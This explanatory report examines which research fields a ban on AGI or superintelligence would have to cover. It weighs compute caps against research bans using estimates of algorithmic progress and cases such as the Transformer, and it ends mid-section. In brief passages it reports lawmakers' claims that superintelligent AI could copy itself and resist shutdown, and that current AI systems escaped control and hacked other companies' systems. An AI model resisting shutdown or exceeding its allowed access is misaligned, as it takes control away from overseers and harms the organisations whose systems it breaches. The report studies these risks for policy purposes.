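# Which research fields a prohibition on AGI development must cover

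## What a ban on AGI would forbid, and why research comes into it

A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid creating AI systems that perform at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to learning an unfamiliar subject. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills against ASI in September 2026, but neither is law.

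Most recent proposals would ban ASI by name, though some would cover AGI too. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. AGI may be close. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The line between AGI and ASI matters less for deciding which research to forbid than for deciding which systems to forbid, because a method that makes training cheaper helps developers build both.

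Developers produce a modern AI system's abilities through training rather than writing them by hand. They start with a model, which is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. They repeatedly run examples through it, measure the error, and shift each number a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. Training usually has a long first phase on broad data (pretraining) and a later phase that shapes particular skills and behaviour (post-training). The arithmetic involved is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total for a model is its training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, reports in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵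 FLOP each, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for a calculation, and two algorithms can reach the same answer in very different numbers of steps. Calculating 3 to the 16th power by repeatedly multiplying by 3 takes 15 multiplications. Repeated squaring takes four: 3 squared is 9, 9 squared is 81, 81 squared is 6,561, and 6,561 squared is 43,046,721. For 3 to the 1,024th power the counts are 1,023 and 10, so the difference grows with the exponent. Algorithmic progress in AI is a similar change of method that gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. One common source is a better optimizer, the rule that decides how far to shift each of the model's numbers after each round of training, which lets the model reach a given error in fewer rounds.

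### Four things a law might forbid

A legislature that wants to stop AGI can restrict the hardware, the training run, the finished system or the research. Most proposals combine these, and the combination determines who the law would affect.

A hardware rule limits who may own AI chips, or makes the owners keep them where inspectors can count them. MIRI's draft does the second, requiring states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about that size. In March 2026, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a blunter measure, a moratorium on AI data centers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) described it as the first bill of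 its kind. Chips are suited to inspection because they are physical objects from very few suppliers. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes.

A training rule forbids one use of chips without restricting the chips themselves. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor any run above 10²² FLOP. All of those 30 or so models used at least ten times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

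Rules about building or releasing a system depend on what the system can do, regardless of what went into it. The American and British bills mainly use rules of this type. However, a regulator can confirm that a system breaks such a rule only after somebody has built it. Both bills therefore also list and regulate warning signs, or "precursors", such as an ability to break into computer networks.

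Finally, a research ban forbids people to do, fund or publish specified work, even if nobody has built anything with it yet. MIRI's draft would restrict research on training methods and AI chips, allowing some of it to continue under monitoring as "controlled research" and prohibiting the rest as "banned research". The British bill goes partway towards a research ban. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, anyone who intentionally works on automating AI research commits an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Only a research ban could apply to a mathematician working with pen and paper, because she owns no cluster, trains no model and releases no system. The rest of this report covers which fields such a ban must include.

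The reason for going so far is a weakness in the hardware and training rules. Both are compute caps, so they hold AI back only while a given capability keeps requiring the same amount of compute. Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous model needs 4 × 10²⁴. The cap blocks that model until a researcher publishes a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of five. The model then takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer can train it without crossing the limit.

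Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, made it practical to train useful AI on commercial chips. They argue that if another such paper made it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, enforcement would have to become far more intrusive and would still fail sooner. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

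They offer no evidence for that figure. A weaker, more plausible claim would be enough for their purpose, namely that most companies and universities will not pay for work that could put their staff in prison, and that the work would go much more slowly without their money and computers. A regulator could also leave research alone and keep lowering the cap, but how long that would work depends on how fast methods improve.

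### Who wants a ban, and who does not

The idea of a ban reached a wide public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement against developing superintelligence. Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they wanted the prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Four other, more detailed proposals are relevant to drafting a ban.

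- **The book.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want governments everywhere to halt the work.
- **The treaty draft.** MIRI's Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025 as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Of the four, it has the most developed treatment of research.
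- **The American bill.** Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would outlaw ASI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).
- **The British bill.** The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, the day Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covered both countries' bills for TIME. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote it.

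Two of these four come from people at MIRI, so they are not four independent judgments. Support extends beyond the drafters, though. More than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Several current employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies endorsed the American bill.

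Neither bill has good prospects. Fortune judged the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The British government has declined to support Sobel's bill, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is open to narrower measures. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law would focus on a way of doing research.

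Supporters of a ban argue mainly that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that a failure might be impossible to undo. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told Parliament such a system would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders and Casar cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. Browne (2026), writing for the defence think tank RUSI, argues that no state gains from a technology that no one can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

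Few of these people oppose AI as such. Casar has said he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from it, and several signatories of the 2025 statement asked for more AI tools that cure diseases. They want to keep application-specific AI, which is built for one kind of task, and ban general AI.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the ban within hours of the Sanders-Casar announcement, almost three weeks before the bill appeared. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in ITIF's statement (2026) that AI's benefits are already tangible while the worst risks remain speculative, that safety work should proceed alongside more capable systems, and that China would continue regardless and take the lead. President Trump also speaks of a race, and told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI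 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Other critics object to the bill's drafting. Del Schlangen argued in Reason that it would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors say today's AI can automate AI research, a trait they propose to ban. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, asked for a more measured approach.

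The point about China is an objection to a ban by one country, but a much weaker one to MIRI's treaty, which would bind China too. It applies to Sanders and Casar, who would have the government seek international agreements but pause American work without waiting for one. The two sides are partly talking about different things when they disagree over whether the risks are speculative. The incidents that Sanders cites are evidence that developers lose control of current systems, but they do not establish that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. Supporters rely on argument for that step. Castro's worry about lost benefits seems strongest against a research ban, because research serves many purposes besides AGI.

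### A better optimizer for weather forecasts

Suppose a researcher at a national weather service trains AI models to forecast storms. Training is slow, so she works on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's numbers in each round of training. She finds a rule that reaches the same forecast error in half as many rounds. The rule takes a list of numbers and, for each one, the direction that would reduce the error, and returns a new list, without using anything specific to weather. A language model is also a list of numbers with an error to reduce. A team in another country reads her paper, puts the rule into its own training code, and finds that its language models now need a third less compute to train.

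The researcher's cluster is small, her training runs fall well under any proposed limit, and her model can only forecast. Yet her paper lets developers achieve slightly more under every compute cap. Work like hers is usually called dual-use research, because it serves both an accepted purpose and the purpose that a ban is meant to stop. Similar cases could arise in optimization, statistics and neuroscience, which are upstream fields, meaning that their results reach AI only after someone adapts them.

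If the law excuses her because she was working on the weather, an AI company can set up a weather group and be excused in the same way. If it forbids her work because of what the method does for language models, it also forbids better storm warnings and punishes her for an effect she may not have known about. She could find out by trying the method on a language model first, but a ban would be meant to prevent that experiment. The existing drafts do not settle her case. MIRI's draft would allow AI for scientific discovery but restrict methods that greatly cut the compute general-purpose systems need, and her optimizer might fit both descriptions.

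Someone would still have to rule on her paper. If a state holds the mandate, officials would decide, such as those in the AI department that Sanders and Casar propose. Under MIRI's draft, the decision would belong to a treaty organisation called the Coalition Technical Body. Its Research Controls division would keep the list of restricted research, overseen by an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Some older proposals assign the decision to a guardian AI, a hypothetical powerful system with the limited task of preventing catastrophes, including rival superintelligences. A national department could stop her only if she worked in its country, but developers anywhere could use her paper once it was online.

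## Checking whether a limit on computing power would be enough

The least intrusive way to stop AGI would be to cap compute and leave research unrestricted. The weather researcher could publish her optimizer without an official having to decide whether to allow it. A cap would work if the compute needed for a dangerous system stayed roughly constant, or fell slowly enough for regulators to keep lowering the cap. It might also work if it left researchers too little compute for the experiments needed to make training more efficient.

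### How a cap wears away

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method reaches a certain performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same performance with a smaller amount, C′. The gain is

f(C) = C / C′

The weather researcher's optimizer let language models train with a third less compute, so C′ is two thirds of C and the gain is 1.5. The gain depends on C because a method may save more on a large training run than on a small one.

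Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the best-known source for the overall rate, uses data on hundreds of past models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft treaty, rounds the yearly figure to 3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, also lists a yearly figure of about 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of about 3-fold based on the falling prices of open models. The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks, because Amodei's is a guess and the last one measures prices rather than training runs.

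If the computation needed to train a given system falls 3-fold a year, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. These are MIRI's thresholds for an outright ban and for requiring approval, so in a little over four years anyone could train, without approval, a model that is just over the ban threshold today.

The limit on unmonitored hardware weakens in the same way. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the 16 that MIRI's draft allows would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. After two years of 3-fold annual progress, the same result would take a ninth of the compute, and the same chips could reach it in about 81 days. After four years, they would need nine days. Real training runs achieve less than a chip's rated speed, so all these times would be longer, but they would shrink at the same rate.

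A regulator could respond by lowering the limit just as quickly. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The regulator would then have to enforce it on single chips and, before long, on ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

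### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Scher and colleagues call this steady erosion the "fast grind", one of their three reasons for restricting research. They present all three reluctantly and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

A limit on computing power also might not be enough because progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the 2017 Transformer design alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. A regulator can anticipate steady progress by lowering a cap on schedule, but a jump might give little warning. A cap with a five-fold safety margin would fail as soon as developers adopted a 7.2-fold improvement. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about innovations that make much better use of the compute spent on fine-tuning a finished model or on running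 it.

Their remaining reason is that somebody might build powerful AI without deep learning, the method of training large networks that all leading systems now use. They think other approaches would probably need far less compute, in which case no plausible cap would stop them. This reason seems the least well supported of the three, because they don't identify an alternative that is close to working, but it affects the list of fields the most. Their plan would first restrict certain machine learning research and could expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to ASI.

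### What researchers could have discovered under a cap

All three reasons assume that research would continue at a useful pace under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this assumption by estimating how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty paper, so this is not an independent check on MIRI's position, but he lists his estimate for every innovation.

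He catalogued 36 improvements in pretraining that developers used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. They include the Transformer, ways of splitting text into units, and ways of dividing a training run among many chips. For each improvement, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and added these estimates up. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware, meaning how many operations it could perform per second. Where papers left out details, he sometimes got figures from the researchers.

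The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s per researcher or company. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

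MIRI's thresholds look even more permissive when compared with his figures. All 36 innovations took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 of them took less than 10²². These figures are totals for whole papers, while the draft's thresholds apply to single training runs, so the draft would have permitted more of the work than this comparison suggests.

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to know that it would come out the same. But many of them briefly needed a lot of hardware. The experiments behind one method for spreading a model across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A limit on hardware would have stopped that work but a limit on total operations would not have, which is a good argument for having both.

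Barnett's method has several weaknesses, and they don't all push the same way.

- **Failed experiments.** Papers report what worked. The true compute behind each innovation, including dead ends, could be much larger.
- **Later confirmation.** Developers often trust an idea only after somebody has tested it at a large scale, and many of the original papers include no such test.
- **Waste.** Researchers at rich companies had little reason to economise. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the compute they used may be well above what they needed.
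- **Coverage.** The study leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything in post-training. Thirteen of the 36 entries have no figure for hardware.

Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at those levels might slow research. But researchers' budgets were growing during this period, and it's hard to say how much of the extra compute they needed.

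### Whether small experiments find the improvements that matter

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system at a time. They swapped out a small Transformer's optimizer, normalisation method and other parts, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

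Most of the changes gave less than a two-fold gain. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and a design called mixture of experts still left the total under 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

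To test whether some gains grow with scale, they then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each family, in which the error above a fixed minimum falls as a power of compute. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. The gain from switching to a Transformer therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.28, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28. A hundred times more compute makes the gain about 3.6 times larger. When they undid several later improvements to the Transformer, the exponent barely changed, so those improvements save about the same share of compute at any size.

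They extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, where the long-run trend among notable AI models stood in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to Transformers. They calculated a further 3.7-fold gain from a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been building models too large for their training data. Everything else they counted multiplied the gain by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. That total covers only the gains the team could reconstruct, and Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times as large.

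The team extrapolated its main result from experiments that used roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per model, about 100,000 times less than the scale of that result. Even with the more careful of the team's two methods, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated in them seems better supported than the estimate of its size.

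If the result is right, a tight compute cap blocks large training runs and also makes new methods less useful, because researchers can't apply them at the scale where they help most. It also makes the best methods harder to find. An architecture that saves a great deal of compute at 10²⁵ FLOP may look like a minor improvement at 10¹⁹, or even a step backwards, and a researcher who can't run the larger test may drop it. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

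How reassuring this is depends on how low the cap is. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is well above the 10²² or so at which the team reconstructed its 3,360-fold gain, so it would have allowed everything they describe. Lowering the cap to 10²² would cut the gain from a Transformer-like change by a factor of about 3.6 but leave most of it.

A fixed cap on compute might also not slow the usual rate of progress much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that comparing new methods with very old ones exaggerates progress, because compute grew enormously in between. But AI companies probably compare this year's methods with last year's, and scale changes much less in that time. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a gain of about 3-fold a year drops to 2.5-fold when compute stays constant.

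Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly at a fixed small scale. They trained models with combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The results are noisy because the models were scored on fairly easy question-answering tests, and the gains may overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Still, this progress is too fast for a regulator to ignore. The results also suggest that a research ban limited to algorithms would leave out the larger source of improvement, since collecting and filtering text isn't usually considered algorithm research.

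The Transformer is a difficult case for anyone who would rely on a cap. Estimates of how much it improved compute efficiency vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold figure to Ho and colleagues, where MIRI cites 7.2-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate for 2017 levels of compute is 77-fold. Even the lowest of these gains would undermine a cap, and the Transformer's inventors used so little compute that none of the caps discussed here would have prevented the discovery. A cap might make such advances rarer or slow their spread, but regulators would lose years of margin if it failed in this way even once.

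### What changed in 2026

Most of these estimates describe progress up to 2023 or 2025, and there are signs that it has sped up since. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made public OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment, so better predictions give a lower loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

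According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct answer a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

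This does not show that compute needs are falling seven times faster, because loss also drops when a developer uses more compute for training, and OpenAI did not publish how much each model took. Raschka says he would still love to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

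In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the break occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump partly reflects that backlog and may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

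Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from post-training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open models with equal loss, capability still rises about half as fast as it does at the open frontier, though he is unsure whether this holds for closed models. A faster fall in loss also need not mean an equally sharp rise in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability measures show no matching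 change in trend, and that METR has only a tentative explanation for the gap.

Developers of frontier models now also worry that research would continue under a limit. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and set out drawbacks of the idea. Lorica summarises two of them. Companies would have an incentive to push harder on post-training, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These drawbacks are close to MIRI's objection to a compute cap.

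AI may also do more of that research itself. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI considers a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to them. A cap on training would not stop existing models from working on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that once AI can largely automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

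### How long a cap could last by itself

The table shows how the earlier calculation changes with the assumed rate. The last column starts from the same two-year run on 16 H100s.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² | Length of the run two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models, if gains multiply | 7.2 years | 202 days |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction for 2012–2023 | 6.2 years | 166 days |
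| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, after Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 81 days |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 3.3 years | 46 days |
| 10-fold | Industry rumours mentioned by Davidson | 2 years | 7 days |

For a pause of two or three years, a low and well-enforced cap might be enough at the slower rates of progress, as long as nobody made another advance as large as the Transformer. But MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and the American bill would outlaw ASI permanently. Even at 2-fold a year, 20 years of progress would reduce a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10¹⁸, which a single H100 can perform in about 17 minutes. Progress might well stall long before that if researchers never got more compute, and no one has evidence on how research would progress under a cap for two decades. A government that relied on the cap alone would be betting on such a stall, and it would probably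 learn that it was wrong only after a method that needs less compute was public.

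## Testing the claim that no clean boundary exists

If a government decides that a compute cap would not last and that it must also restrict research, critics will object that nobody can draw the line between research that leads to AGI and research that doesn't. Their argument has four steps.

1. Advances that help developers build AGI often come from people who are working on something else.
2. When such an advance appears, nobody can tell it apart from the thousands of others that will never matter for AGI.
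3. A ban on work that aims at AGI will therefore miss many of the advances that count.
4. A ban that misses none of them must cover every field they might come from, which means most of computer science and a good deal beyond it.

The weather researcher's optimizer illustrates the first two steps. If all four steps hold, a legislature has to choose between a ban that fails and a ban that hardly anyone would accept. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that once somebody has published an idea outside the ban, it is too late to stop anyone from using it to build AGI.

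### From nanotechnology to the mathematics of AI

The argument is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for the "relinquishment" of dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). His worries about robotics included machines more intelligent than people. He wanted to limit all three technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

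Joy recognized the boundary problem. He wrote that the harder it is for inspectors to tell relinquished work from legitimate work, the harder relinquishment is to verify. He thought nuclear technology in 1945 had separated reasonably well into commercial and military uses, but that his three fields did not. His observations also support the critics' first two steps. In his experience, the big advances in information technology came from physical scientists rather than computer scientists, and he described the danger as the sum of many small, individually sensible advances. He still considered verification difficult but possible, though he named broad fields and did not work out which research within them should stop.

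In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied six months later that the real disagreement was over how narrowly to define what should be given up. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. He also considered it untenable to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because a general trend towards smaller devices was leading there and "myriad projects with diverse goals" were pursuing it. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science. He expected a broad ban to push the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

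Yet Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. A safer machine would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse.

Kurzweil's line depends on a property of the machine, regardless of the purpose of the research behind it. Casar's suggested "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is probably the nearest equivalent for AI. Such a rule is much easier to state than a list of forbidden fields. However, it does not cover research that makes the forbidden thing cheaper to build, which is the research that gradually weakens a compute cap. Kurzweil's examples therefore show that a clear line is possible for machines,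 but not for the research a ban would need to cover.

Another reply to Joy, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), rejected any halt to computer science research, arguing that it is arrogant to think human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. This is an extreme form of the second step, and it also rules out promising that the research is safe, since that would require foreseeing where it leads.

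In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described meetings with Biden administration officials in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview with Bari Weiss for The Free Press. He said he told them the government could not lock AI down because the mathematics was already public. By his account, officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI.

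Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, later gave his own version to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He recalled saying that AI is mathematics at its core, so regulating models means either outlawing parts of mathematics or telling people "you can't do enough math". He said a White House official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. The two accounts agree on the main point, but Andreessen's is more sweeping and describes entire branches of physics going dark.

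The accounts are not independent, and both men had an interest in the matter. Their firm invests in AI start-ups, and Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump's campaign. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody knows how the other people in the room would recall the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were much milder. In March 2026, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of the interview, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, but his post offered no evidence.

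No official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about mathematics. The closest thing to a denial concerns a different claim from the same interview, that officials meant to let only two or three AI companies survive. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't think that was true and had never heard anything like it in meetings with the administration.

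Even an accurate report of the remark would show only that one official thought such a ban possible. Horowitz more usefully distinguishes a compute cap, which limits how much mathematics people can do, from a research ban, which outlaws parts of it. He finds both absurd, but a law against writing computer viruses also outlaws certain sequences of instructions, and few people would call it a ban on arithmetic. We can therefore conclude very little from the fact that AI is made of mathematics. A clean boundary depends on whether anyone could have picked out the important parts in advance, and the history of AI offers some evidence on that.

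### Where two parts of today's language models came from

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a better way to translate English into German and French. The leading translation networks of the time read a sentence one word after another, so chips that can do many calculations at once were idle much of the time. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another in parallel, which suits those chips far better. Barnett's estimate of the computation used for all the paper's experiments comes to about 11 hours on a single H100 at its rated speed. A year later OpenAI used the design in its first GPT, a model that learned from general text instead of translated sentences.

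A ban that spared application-specific AI would probably have spared the Transformer, since translation is a specific application. But "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, was recognizably machine learning research, mostly by people at Google, one of the leading AI companies. The paper also reported results on a grammar task and plans to extend the design to images, audio and video. An official reading it that year could have seen that the design was a general method for handling sequences of any kind, though not that it would matter more than the year's other designs. The case supports the claim that useful advances come from work with other aims, but only weakly supports the claim that nothing identifies those advances when they appear.

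Byte-pair encoding is a better case for the critics. The programmer Philip Gage published it in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (1994) as a way to make files smaller. The method finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it everywhere with one new symbol, and repeats. In the text "banana bandana", the most common pair is "an", which occurs four times. Replacing it with X gives "bXXa bXdXa". Replacing "bX" with Y then gives "YXa YdXa", and replacing "Xa" with Z gives "YZ YdZ". This shortens the text from 14 symbols to six, not counting the key needed to restore it.

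The method has now picked out "ban" and "ana", which appear in both words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) used it to solve a problem in translation, where networks had a fixed vocabulary and struggled with any word outside it. A network whose vocabulary consists of frequent pieces can assemble words that were not in its training data. OpenAI's first GPT also used byte-pair encoding, which is among the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue.

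Nobody could have predicted from Gage's article that it would help anyone build a language model 24 years later. A ban broad enough to stop the article would have had to cover file compression. Stopping it might also have achieved nothing, because Google researchers described a similar way of splitting words in 2012 while working on Japanese and Korean voice search. Because similar methods came out of work on different problems, any single upstream paper matters less and the idea is harder to suppress.

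Two famous cases can't show how common either pattern is. Barnett gives six of his 36 innovations as examples, and all six come from papers about neural networks, so a ban on neural network research would have covered them all. Five of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, which any ban would cover, although he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. Both facts support a fairly narrow ban. But Barnett counts the paper that introduced each method to AI and not the earlier work behind it, so his figures leave out Gage's contribution and would leave out any others like it.

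### How far research usually is from its uses

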